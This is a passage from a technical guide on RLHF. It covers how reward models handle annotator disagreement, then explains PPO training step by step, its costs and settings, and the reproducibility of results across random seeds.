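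A policy that matches the split in annotators' preferences may not serve users better than one that always gives the majority answer. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, as the annotators did, and the policy cannot tell which users are which. If it always writes A, 60% of users get the answer they prefer. If it writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, that share falls to 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. Matching the population makes sense for a model that simulates survey answers or has several attempts at a hard problem, but it leaves the answer to chance when the model is advising one person.

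Amplifying the majority is also useful when the minority judgments are mistakes. Slocum and colleagues got their best results with settings between the standard penalty and full proportionality, and suggest that noise in the comparisons is one reason.

A single answer can sometimes serve people who disagree. Conitzer and colleagues propose choosing a small set of answers that together represent what people want, then merging them into one reply. This works well for a question such as when Malaysia became independent, because the reply can give both 1957 and 1963 and explain the difference. It works less well for a grieving user, who probably doesn't want a survey of religious and secular views.

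### Rewards that record disagreement

An ordinary reward model gives a divisive answer and a mediocre one much the same score. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train a model to output a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, the output is a mean μ and a spread s, and the probability that people prefer A to B becomes

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model can learn the spread without knowing who made each comparison. If an answer beats excellent answers surprisingly often and also loses to poor ones surprisingly often, a wide spread explains its record better than any single score.

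The researchers tested this on Anthropic's early data, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. The drop revealed the conflict even though the model was given no information about the two sets of instructions.

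A team can use the spread to score answers cautiously, comparing them at a low percentile instead of at the mean. Suppose a bland answer has a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.2, and a divisive one has a mean of 1.2 and a spread of 1.5. At the first percentile, the bland answer scores about 0.5 and the divisive one about −2.3. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied this method to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of the prompts. Their best cautious version did so for 13%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Without cautious scoring, the same model preferred the harmful answer for 32%, so the improvement came from the caution.

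The experiment tested reward models on pairs of answers and did not train a policy. Caution also has a drawback outside safety, because it lowers the score of any answer that some people dislike, including the religious reply that 40% of grieving users may want. For matters of taste and values, the spread is more useful for finding the prompts that divide people.

### Separate and steerable reward models

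If a system knows which group a user belongs to, it doesn't have to compromise between groups. The simplest approach is to train a separate reward model and policy for each group. Conitzer and colleagues discuss this option and also suggest collecting the comparisons first, then grouping people by their pattern of choices. This avoids assuming that nationality is the division that matters.

A design that needs less data from each group trains one reward model and gives it a description of the annotator along with the prompt and the answer. The model learns what the groups have in common from everyone's data, and needs group data only to learn the differences. Conitzer and colleagues propose using such a model to predict how a representative sample of people would rate an answer, then combining the predictions with a voting rule. The result is still a single score, but the developers have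 to choose the rule explicitly and publish it.

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, provide a test with real people's choices. They start from a general reward model and fine-tune a copy for each of seven countries, using comparisons from PRISM. The method, SCPO, has two steps:

1. Filtering removes comparisons where the general model already agrees clearly with the participant, since these teach it nothing about the country.
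2. Weighting gives less influence to the remaining comparisons the more strongly the general model disagrees, because a drastic disagreement may be an error or an extreme view. In the basic setting, a comparison that the general model scores one point the wrong way counts for 37% of its normal weight, and one that it scores three points the wrong way counts for 5%.

The table shows how often each version predicted the choices of held-out participants, averaged over the seven countries. The researchers ran the experiment on a small reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant and on the larger Tülu 3 reward model.

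| | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| General reward model | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| Fine-tuned on all of a country's comparisons | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| SCPO, weighting only | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| SCPO, filtering and weighting, tuned settings | 63.4% | 61.8% |

On the small model, the best version of SCPO beat plain fine-tuning by 1.3 points. On the larger model, the best version gained 0.1 points, and the version with both steps did worse than the untouched general model. Oh and colleagues report gains of up to seven points, but that figure is for Mexico alone, on the small model.

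The method also learned little about the preferences particular to each country. On comparisons where participants disagreed with the general model, the tuned small model matched the participants' choices only 29% of the time, against 27% after plain fine-tuning. This is partly deliberate, because the weighting is meant to limit the effect of such preferences. Results looked much better in a second test, on survey questions, where the match with national opinion rose from 83% to 90%. But that test covered only four countries, chosen because SCPO had already done best there.

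The data were limited. Oh and colleagues dropped countries with 20 or fewer participants and held out 15% of people for testing, so a country just above the threshold would be tested on about three people. All the comparisons were in English, including those from Chile and Mexico. The results give a team little reason to expect much from splitting a general dataset by country, though they do not rule out distinctive preferences in each country.

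### The worst-off group and the individual

Another family of methods keeps one model but changes its objective. Oh and colleagues describe group robust preference optimization as minimising the loss of whichever group the model currently serves worst. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer gives everybody 2 units of satisfaction, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a rule that protects the worst-off group picks the first.

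This would help the low-income students in the Pell Grant example if the developers had recorded income. But a group whose labels are careless will have a high loss whatever the model does, so training may focus on fitting noise. And as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn, giving more weight to the people with the most extreme preferences can be dangerous.

Personalisation methods fit the reward model to each user instead of a group. PAL describes each user as a mixture of a few typical sets of preferences, so it needs only a handful of choices to place someone new. VPL infers a compact representation of the user from past choices and gives it to the reward model. Oh and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly tested these methods on artificial or image data, so there is little evidence of how well they handle religious or political differences in text.

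The main worry with personalised rewards is flattery, because many people prefer answers that agree with them. In pooled data, people who like hearing that a tax cut will work are offset by people who like hearing that it won't. A reward fitted to one person lacks this balance, so a policy trained on it can learn to agree with that person. Limiting personalisation to length, tone and level of detail avoids most of the problem. Oh and colleagues add that a model steered towards a region's preferences could produce propaganda tailored to that region.

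Tailored models can leak information too. In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) fine-tuned a model on average survey answers from different regions. An attacker with access to the model's weights was likely to identify which region a record came from. The risk is presumably greater for small groups or data about one person.

### Which disagreements deserve their own reward

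Dividing the data by country makes it more expensive to collect enough. At the crowd price given earlier, $80,000 for 10,000 comparisons, buying that many for each of seven countries costs $560,000. Starting from a shared model reduces the number of comparisons needed, but nobody has established by how much.

The new groups will also contain minorities. A reward model for young Malaysians would be trained on the preferences of people who are almost evenly divided over Bumiputera privileges, as described earlier, and with a small β the language model would present the slightly more common view as the national one. Separate models therefore still have the 60/40 problem within each group, unless the groups match how people actually disagree.

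Some splits don't reflect any real disagreement. If each judgement matches the person's real preference 80% of the time, as the repeated comparisons suggested earlier, a group that agrees completely will still produce an 80/20 split. With the same error rate, an observed 60/40 split would correspond to a real split of about 67/33. Averaging is the right way to handle the part of a split that comes from error, and a team that fits a separate reward model to every disagreement will preserve mistakes.

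For some questions, one standard should apply even when people really disagree. A majority of annotators can believe something false, and a model that tells each group what it already believes about vaccines serves none of them. When a request is dangerous, the person who might be hurt is often neither the user nor an annotator, so the preferences of users and annotators can't settle how the model should respond. Conitzer and colleagues add that a national government may want one system for all its citizens, and that separate systems with different goals could come into conflict. But somebody has to write the shared standard, and if a small team does so privately, its own preferences become the standard, much as happened with InstructGPT.

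### Choosing an approach

The choice depends mainly on why people disagree.

| What the comparisons show | Sensible treatment | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| People contradict their own earlier choices | One reward model, with more judgements per pair | Some repeated comparisons |
| One answer is false or endangers others | One written standard | An open process for setting it |
| People accept several of the answers | Ties in the data, or one reply that covers the main views | Accept-or-reject ratings |
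| Membership of a group predicts choices | One reward model with the group as an input | Enough comparisons per group, and users who state their group |
| Individuals differ in taste | Personalisation of style only | Several comparisons per person, and consent |
| People are divided and nobody knows why | A reward model that outputs a spread, to find the divisive prompts | Ordinary comparisons |

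Most teams should start with one reward model and replace it only if a test shows it is inadequate. They can train a second version that also takes the annotator's group as input, then compare how well the two predict the choices of people who are not in the training data. If the versions make different predictions on a fifth of pairs, it takes about 4,000 held-out comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement, and more if the comparisons come from only a few people. If the second version does no better, the groups are the wrong ones or there is too little data, and separate policies would add cost without serving anyone better.

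The policy needs to be tested separately from the reward model, because it can almost always give the majority's kind of answer even when the reward model accurately predicts a 60/40 split. A team can take 50 prompts on which annotators split roughly 60/40, sample 100 answers to each, and count how often the minority's kind of answer appears. If it almost never does, the team can raise the KL penalty coefficient β, reward variety separately, or let users choose which kind of answer they want.

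## Training the policy with PPO, step by step

A reward model scores whole answers, but training has to change the probabilities of individual tokens. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses those scores to adjust the probabilities. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for simulated robots and Atari games.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, published the full settings of an openly reproducible version for language models. They repeated OpenAI's earlier work on summarising Reddit posts, using models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. One iteration of their training goes like this:

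1. The policy writes a summary of each of 512 posts, and the software records the probability of every token it chose.
2. The reward model gives each summary one score.
3. The software compares the policy's token probabilities with the reference model's and subtracts a KL penalty at every token.
4. A second network, the critic, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. From these predictions the software calculates each token's advantage, which is how much better or worse than expected things went after the policy chose it.
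5. The software updates the policy and the critic four times on the same 512 summaries, then discards the summaries and starts again with the new policy.

A full run uses a million summaries, which makes nearly 2,000 iterations.

### A reward for every token

The reward model's score is valid only at the token that marks the end of an answer. The model also produces numbers at earlier tokens, but these are meaningless because its training never used them. A summary that has not ended after 53 tokens has no valid score, so the software gives it −1.

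Every token also receives a KL penalty:

r_t = −β · log(π_old(y_t) / π_ref(y_t)), with the score added at the last token

Here y_t is the token at position t, π_old is the policy that wrote the answer and π_ref is the reference model. Both probabilities depend on the prompt and on the tokens before y_t. Suppose the policy is writing the bear story from the first section and gives the token "seal" a probability of 0.20, while the reference model gives it 0.10. With β at 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 × log(0.20/0.10), or about 0.035. If the reference model had given "seal" the higher probability, the policy would have received a small bonus instead. On average the penalties outweigh the bonuses, and the sum of the log ratios over an answer estimates the KL divergence.

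### What the critic adds

If training simply raised the probability of every token in a high-scoring story, it would also reward the weak sentences in it. Over enough stories the errors would average out, but that would take a great many. The critic reduces the noise by supplying an expectation to compare the result with. It starts from the prompt and the tokens written so far, s_t, and predicts the reward still to come, V(s_t). The surprise at one token is

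δ_t = r_t + γ · V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

This is the reward received at the token plus the change in the critic's prediction. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Huang and colleagues set it to 1, so later rewards count in full.

Generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed and tested on simulated walking, adds up the surprises from a token onwards:

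Â_t = δ_t + (γλ) · δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² · δ_{t+2} + …

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the later surprises count. Suppose a bear story has three tokens left. The critic predicts a reward of 1.0 before the first of them, 1.6 after it and 1.4 after the second, and the finished story scores 2.0. Leaving out the KL penalty, the advantages are:

| Token | Surprise | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
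|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Second | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With λ at 0, training discourages the second token because the critic's prediction fell when the policy wrote it, but with λ at 1, training encourages the same token because the story ended 0.4 points above the prediction just before it. Setting λ to 1 avoids bias from the critic's mistakes, but each advantage includes random variation from everything written afterwards. Setting it to 0 removes most of that variation but relies completely on the critic. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues consider bias the more serious problem because collecting more samples does not remove it.

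The effect of λ depends on the length of the answer. At λ = 0.95, the weight of a later surprise halves about every 13 tokens. In a 53-token summary, the surprise at the last token still has 7% of its full weight in the first token's advantage. In a 1,000-token answer it has practically none, so the advantages of the early tokens depend almost wholly on the critic. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) set λ to 1 when they trained a model to write mathematical solutions of up to 5,120 tokens.

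The critic learns by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the reward that followed. Its early predictions can be very wrong. Li and colleagues gave their critic a new output layer and tracked its explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a constant guess. It began at −32 and took 800 steps to reach about 0.55. Huang and colleagues avoided this by copying the critic from the reward model. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) found that the critic's starting model hardly affected the final result, but that training the critic alone first made the run steadier. A poor critic can also destabilise the policy, as the section on collapse explains.

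### How clipping works

Writing new answers is slow, so PPO can use each batch for several updates. After the first update, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. PPO measures the difference at each token with a probability ratio:

ρ_t = π(y_t) / π_old(y_t)

The ratio compares the policy being updated, π, with the version that wrote the answer, and it starts at 1. PPO then maximises the average over all tokens of

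min(ρ_t · Â_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â_t)

The clip function leaves a ratio unchanged if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise sets it to the nearer limit. If ε is 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

Suppose the probability of "seal" was 0.20 when the policy wrote the story and is 0.30 after two updates, a ratio of 1.5. If the advantage is +2, the first term is 3.0 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. PPO takes the smaller, 2.4. Any higher ratio would also give 2.4, so this token no longer contributes to the update.

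If the advantage is −2, the terms are −3.0 and −2.4, and the smaller is now the unclipped −3.0. Lowering the ratio would improve it, so training pushes the probability of "seal" back down. This case can arise because all tokens share the same parameters: an update meant for other tokens may have made a bad one more likely. The rule is the same when the ratio has fallen too far:

| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Value PPO uses | Effect on the token |
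|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | No further push |
| 1.5 | −2 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | Push down |
| 0.5 | +2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Push up |
| 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | No further push |

Clipping limits how far the policy moves from where it started each iteration, so small changes can still add up over many iterations. A token whose probability rises by 20% in every iteration goes from 1% to 38% in 20 iterations without ever passing the limit. Only the KL penalty restrains this drift, because its reference model stays the same throughout.

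The original tests of PPO used seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that 0 was a random policy and 1 the best result. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε at 0.2, 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. Without clipping or any other restraint, the average was −0.39, pulled down by one task on which training did much worse than acting at random. The networks had two layers of 64 units, so these results are weak evidence for choosing ε for language models. Huang and colleagues and Li and colleagues also used 0.2.

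### What it costs to run

*RPEG* (2026) counts six model operations in one PPO iteration. The policy generates answers, and the reward model, reference model and critic each process them. The last two operations train the policy and the critic.

The two models in training need far more memory than the two frozen ones. Li and colleagues calculate that a frozen model takes 2 bytes per parameter and a model in training takes 16, because the software also stores gradients, a more precise copy of the weights and the optimiser's running averages. If all four models have 7 billion parameters, the policy and the critic need 112 gigabytes each, and the reward and reference models need 14 each. The total is 252 gigabytes, more than three 80-gigabyte A100 processors can hold, even before the software stores any intermediate results. Running the finished model takes 14 gigabytes. Using a smaller reward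 model and critic reduces the total. Huang and colleagues, working with 6.9-billion-parameter models on machines with eight H100 processors, moved the frozen models to the computers' ordinary memory.

Li and colleagues also timed their PPO steps. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on eight A100s, with 1,024 solutions per step.

| Part of the step | Median seconds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the answers | 181 | 31% |
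| Recomputing token probabilities | 43 | 7% |
| Critic's predictions | 38 | 7% |
| Advantages and copying weights | 6 | 1% |
| Updating the policy | 160 | 27% |
| Updating the critic | 151 | 26% |
| Whole step | 582 | |

The critic accounts for nearly a third of the time. The step needed no reward model, because an automatic check scored the solutions, and no reference model, because there was no KL penalty. Each would probably add about 40 seconds if it were the same size as the policy, since the other single passes take about that long.

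Writing the answers can take a much larger share of RLHF time, more than 68.4% according to *RLHFSpec* (2025). *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the policy has to write one token after another, while the other models can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. *OPPO* (2025) describes how a few long answers hold up the whole step. The share therefore varies with the length of the answers and with the software.

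Long answers make the updates slower too. In *PS-PPO*, Hwang and Kim (2026) timed the update stage of DAPO, a relative of PPO that has no critic. It took 3.2 seconds per step with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 7.8 seconds with a limit of 4,096.

Li and colleagues' 300-step run used 388 processor-hours. At the $1.75 an hour quoted earlier for a rented processor, that run would cost about $680, while 10,000 crowd comparisons cost $26,700. But a team usually needs more than one run. Li and colleagues logged 74 runs of at least 60 steps, and 31 of them failed. Seventy-four runs of 300 steps would cost about $50,000, so for a small team, searching for settings that work can cost more than the human data.

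### The settings an operator chooses

The published values below come from InstructGPT, Anthropic's early work and the experiments of Huang, Zheng, Li and their colleagues.

| Setting | Published values | If too low | If too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient β | 0.001 to 0.05 | The policy drifts into text that the reward model scores badly | The policy hardly changes |
| Clip limit ε | 0.2 | Learning is slow | One batch can change the policy too much |
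| Policy learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | The run wastes expensive answers on tiny changes | Updates overshoot and can damage the model's language |
| Answers per batch | 128 to 1,024 | Chance differences between answers dominate the update | Each update needs more generation |
| Updates per batch | 1 to 4 | The run needs more new answers | The policy trains on answers it would no longer write |
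| Length limit in tokens | 53 to 5,120 | Many answers stop before they are finished | Generation and updates take longer |
| λ | 0.95 to 1 | Advantages inherit the critic's errors | Advantages include more luck |

The settings interact, so choosing them one at a time doesn't work. For example, a higher learning rate makes each extra update on the same batch riskier.

Researchers disagree about β. Zheng and colleagues report that Anthropic used 0.001 and saw no significant effect from the penalty, but they found a penalty of 0.05 critical to stability in their own runs. The two groups used different models, data and reward models. A β that suits one reward model can be far too weak for another whose scores vary more.

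In Li and colleagues' experiments, 23 of the 29 runs with more than one update per batch failed, because the randomness of the policy's word choice either collapsed or kept growing. With a single update, 8 of 45 runs failed, and none of the 25 with 1,024 answers per batch did. The runs also differed in starting model, length limit and reward, so the number of updates may not explain the whole difference in failure rates. Huang and colleagues made four updates per batch and still trained good models, perhaps because their summaries were short.

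PPO was designed to reuse answers over several updates, which a single update per batch does not do. Clipping, PPO's best-known feature, also has no effect in this case, because the ratio is exactly 1 when the only update begins. Clipping therefore did not contribute to the stability of these runs, which Li and colleagues attribute to small steps averaged over many answers.

A shorter length limit saves money but lowers quality somewhat. When Li and colleagues cut the limit for PPO from 5,120 tokens to 4,096, a 300-step run took 327 processor-hours instead of 388, and average accuracy on two sets of competition problems fell from 48.3% to 46.6%. They ran each version once, so part of the difference may be chance.

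### Where PPO's guarantees end

PPO developed from trust region policy optimization, whose theory guarantees a minimum performance for an updated policy. That minimum falls as the policy moves further from the old one. PPO replaces the explicit limit on that distance with clipping, which is simpler to program but loses the guarantee. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) points out that clipping cannot keep the ratio within the clipping limits. One large update can move a token's ratio from 1 to 1.5. If the token's advantage is positive, its term in the objective does not pull the ratio back, and updates for other tokens can push it further.

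The ratio is also a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two tokens. One rises from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01, a ratio of 100, so clipping can block any further increase although only 1% of the probability has moved. The other falls from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.81, which is inside the limits although 19% of the probability has moved. Clipping can therefore slow the learning of rare words while allowing large changes to common ones. *BandPO* (2026) describes the theory of clipping for language models as under-explored, so the support for clipping comes mostly from experience.

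Even a perfect guarantee would apply only to the reward model's score. Two of Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85. At a β of 0.05, the larger divergence reduced the reward by 4.25 points per summary, yet both runs still achieved a higher total reward after the penalty. Their summaries included long strings of words with no spaces between them. GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries from these runs to human-written ones less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the best 6.9-billion-parameter model. PPO had increased the total reward as intended, but the reward model gave high scores to summaries that people would not like.

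The usual training curves do not show this over-optimisation. In Zheng and colleagues' runs with standard PPO, the training loss settled smoothly and the reward rose, but answers from higher-scoring policies were no better in human or GPT-4 evaluations.

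## Reproducing a PPO result

A published PPO result can fail to reproduce in three ways. Running the same code again may produce a different model. Another team may be unable to rebuild the method from its description. And the conclusion may depend on the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in a run, such as the order of the prompts, the tokens the policy samples and the starting values of any new layer. Fixing the seed makes a run easier to repeat, but it doesn't show that another seed would lead to the same conclusion.

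Researchers first documented these problems on simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average results differed enough to look as if they came from different algorithms. Different programmers' versions of one algorithm also gave very different results. In *Implementation Matters in Deep RL* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues examined steps that PPO's usual code contains but papers barely mention, such as rescaling rewards. These steps accounted for most of PPO's advantage over trust region policy optimization, the method it replaced.

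### Running the same code again

Repeating a PPO run with the same seed may not give the same result. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) studied PPO for choosing investments. Runs with the same settings, seed, processor and starting weights gave validation results from −5.1% to +33.5%, which is 72% of the range found across 100 different seeds. The researchers suspect tiny rounding differences, though they did not measure their effect. A rounding difference can change one of the policy's choices, so that the next update learns from different data. Fixing the order of the calculations makes runs with the same seed repeatable, but slower. The network was very different from a language model, but language models probably have the same problem, because changing one token alters the rest of the answer.

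Repeating the evaluation can be just as hard. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes sending the same request to a hosted language model 50 times with a fixed seed. The first three replies contained three different programs, and only 18 of the 50 programs were fully correct. A team that uses a hosted model to judge win rates should save every verdict, because rerunning the evaluation may produce different ones.

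### Rebuilding OpenAI's summarisation work

Huang and colleagues made the most thorough public attempt to rebuild a PPO result for language models. They chose OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts partly because summaries are short and bad ones are easy to recognise. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and ran all three stages of RLHF with four random seeds at each size. OpenAI had searched for a good learning rate at each stage, but Huang and colleagues used the same rate throughout so that others could repeat the work without a search.

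OpenAI's paper did not contain everything Huang and colleagues needed to reproduce the result. It described training on a million summaries, but the dataset had only 116,722 posts, so they guessed that OpenAI had reshuffled and reused the posts. The paper also gave the wrong formula for the starting weights of the reward model's final layer, and they found the right one in the released code. They worked out how to treat unfinished summaries partly from OpenAI's released model, whose summaries always ended within the length limit. In all, they list 25 details, most of which a short description of the method would leave out.

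One step in reproducing a PPO result is to turn off dropout, which disables a random part of the network on each pass to prevent memorisation. With dropout on, the same weights give different probabilities for the same token from one pass to the next, so PPO's probability ratio no longer starts at 1, and PPO treats random noise as a change in the policy. The noise also makes the KL penalty unreliable.

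Another is to use a separate padding token. Training software pads short texts to make every text in a batch the same length, and it ignores the padding when calculating the loss. Many programmers use the end-of-answer token as padding. The software then ignores the real end tokens too, and the model never learns to stop. In PPO, such a model would get the fixed score of −1 for almost every summary, so it would have very little to learn from.

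Reward-model scores have no natural zero, so a fixed score of −1 for unfinished answers can be harsh in one run and mild in another. Even after Huang and colleagues had set the average for human-written summaries to 0, average scores on the validation data depended heavily on the seed. For the 2.8-billion-parameter reward models, the standard deviation between seeds was 2.4 points, more than the penalty itself. In one published example, the smallest fine-tuned model wrote a complete summary that scored −3.4, so leaving it unfinished would have improved its score. A team that copies this rule should track how many answers end properly.

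The list also includes copying the critic from the reward model, which gives the policy more useful updates early on. Reward whitening, which divides the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation, is the only detail that Huang and colleagues tested by comparing finished policies with and without it. Policies trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries and won fewer comparisons, but at equal lengths the two versions performed about the same. A team could therefore match every other setting and still report a lower win rate because of one optional line of code. The case for most other details rests on reasoning and earlier experience. At least one barely matters, since padding on the left instead of the right changed the largest reward model's average score by 0.0005.

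Like OpenAI's models, the rebuilt models improved with size. Reward-model accuracy rose from 62.8% for the smallest model to 66.9% and 68.9% for the two larger ones, and the two larger policies beat a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. Huang and colleagues used different pretrained models and had GPT-3.5 judge the summaries instead of people, so they reproduced the trend but not OpenAI's win rates.

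Some mistakes produce no error message. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, ran PPO on 15 combinations of small models and datasets and found that a popular software library could freeze the weights it was supposed to train. The policy still generated answers and the software still calculated a loss, but the weights never changed. A team that missed this might report that PPO doesn't work on small models. Comparing the weights before and after the first update would reveal the problem.

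### The seeds that failed

Two of the four runs that Huang and colleagues trained at 1 billion parameters failed, with the KL divergences of about 50 and 85 described in the previous section. Those two runs had the highest total reward, so a team that chose its best seed by training reward would have chosen a failed run.

Testing the reward models for accuracy would not have revealed which runs were at risk, because accuracy at this size varied between seeds by only 0.2 points. Agreement with GPT-3.5 was a better warning. The smallest reward models agreed with it on only about 40% of pairs, which is below chance, while the larger ones agreed on 73% and 77%. But 40% is the average for all four seeds, so it does not explain why two of the policies escaped.

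Four runs give only a rough estimate of how often training fails. With two failures in four, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 7% to 93%. Huang and colleagues report this failure only for the smallest models. Larger models may well fail less often, but these experiments don't establish it, because even if 31% of larger runs failed, eight in a row would still succeed about one time in twenty.

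### How much results vary between seeds in 2026

Several recent papers report small differences between seeds. In *MLToolBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the main reinforcement learning method beat the standard one by 21.2 points in a single comparison and by 20.8 points averaged over three seeds. All the runs started from the same fine-tuned model, so this tests only the reinforcement learning stage. *PRIOR* (2026), on training models to use image tools, and *QLPO* (2026), on making reasoning shorter, also report three seeds each. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) used RLOO, a method without a critic, to compare eight sources of training data for software agents.

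In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found much larger differences when they fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The spread was roughly twice the error they had expected from testing on only 1,000 questions, and larger than any effect they had been trying to explain. They report that checking the seed took one extra training run and overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

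| | Training method | Variation between runs, in points | Differences studied, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PRIOR* | GRPO | Standard deviations of 0.2 and 1.1 | 2.1 |
| *QLPO* | GRPO and a variant | Standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.3 and 0.4 |
| Raoof and colleagues | RLOO | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Supervised fine-tuning | Standard deviation of 4.4 | 3.2 and 6.3 |

The small variation in this table is weak evidence that PPO runs are reliable, because none of these experiments used PPO, and the methods they used have no critic that can go wrong. The GRPO runs were also short (32 updates in *PRIOR* and 100 in Yu and colleagues' work), while Huang and colleagues' PPO runs lasted nearly 2,000 iterations and had far more time to drift apart.

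Recent PPO experiments do not fill the gap. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proposes changes to stabilise the critic, but its main comparison shows only one run per method and task. It reports relative gains over PPO of 14.9% on coding, 2.3% on mathematics and 9.5% on search. Gains on all three tasks are encouraging, but the one on mathematics is small enough that it could easily come from the seed. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) reports five PPO runs, but the policy chose drug doses and was not a language model. The runs selected the correct dose between 53.8% and 58.1% of the time, a wider range than the test's sampling error.

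Changing the seed can also affect one measure but not another. All three of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's models reasoned in Greek, regardless of their scores. In *QLPO*, the accuracy gain was within the variation between seeds, but answers became 27% shorter on one model and 49% shorter on the other, both well beyond that variation.

An average score can hide differences between training runs. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned an older language model five times on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy averaged 68%, but any two of the models gave the same answer only 79% of the time. Two RLHF models with equal win rates could likewise give the same user quite different answers.

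### How many runs a two-point gain needs

Suppose that policies trained with an old recipe win 60% of comparisons against a set of reference answers, and a new recipe raises this to 62%. The aim is an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level.

For one finished policy from each recipe, the only uncertainty comes from the choice of test prompts. If each policy answers different prompts, it takes about 9,300 prompts per policy. If both answer the same prompts, and the judge's verdicts on them differ for 30% of the prompts, about 5,900 are enough. But this would show only that one finished policy is better than another. To show that the recipe is better, the team has to train several policies with each one:

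runs per recipe = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ² + p(1 − p)/m) / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds, p is the win rate, m is the number of prompts used to test each run and Δ is the gain. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detection. With p at 0.6 and Δ at 0.02, the formula gives these numbers of runs for each recipe:

| Standard deviation between seeds | 500 prompts per run | 1,000 prompts per run | 5,000 prompts per run |
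|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 23 | 14 | 6 |
| 2 points | 35 | 26 | 18 |
| 4.4 points | 95 | 86 | 78 |

The table assumes new prompts for every run, and its smallest numbers should be one or two higher because the team also has to estimate σ. Adding prompts saves many runs if seeds make little difference, but hardly helps if they matter as much as in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's experiment. Their estimate of 4.4 points is very uncertain, since three runs are compatible with anything from 2.3 to 27.7.

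A single run of each recipe is very weak evidence of which is better. If scores have a standard deviation of two points across seeds and the recipes are equally good, the new one will still appear at least two points better 24% of the time, even with unlimited prompts. Choosing the best of five seeds adds about 2.3 points on average, so a team that does this for its own method but runs the old one only once can get the whole two-point gain from selection alone.

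Judging can cost more than training. At the prices given earlier, if each run cost as much as Li and colleagues' 300-step run, training the six runs per recipe in the top row would cost about $8,200. The 60,000 verdicts needed to judge them would cost $12,000 from an AI judge or $162,000 from crowd workers. With human judges, training 14 policies per recipe and testing each on 1,000 prompts would be cheaper, at about $95,000 in total.

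Reducing the variation between runs also reduces how many are needed. *What Broke & Why* reports that training with weights stored in a 4-bit format cut the standard deviation to a third, which lowered the number of runs needed for one claim from 56 to about 7. Comparing the recipes seed by seed can help too, if each pair of runs starts from the same fine-tuned model and reward model. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) measured the benefit of DPO this way and found that it averaged 0.089 on one score over five seeds, with a standard deviation of only 0.010.

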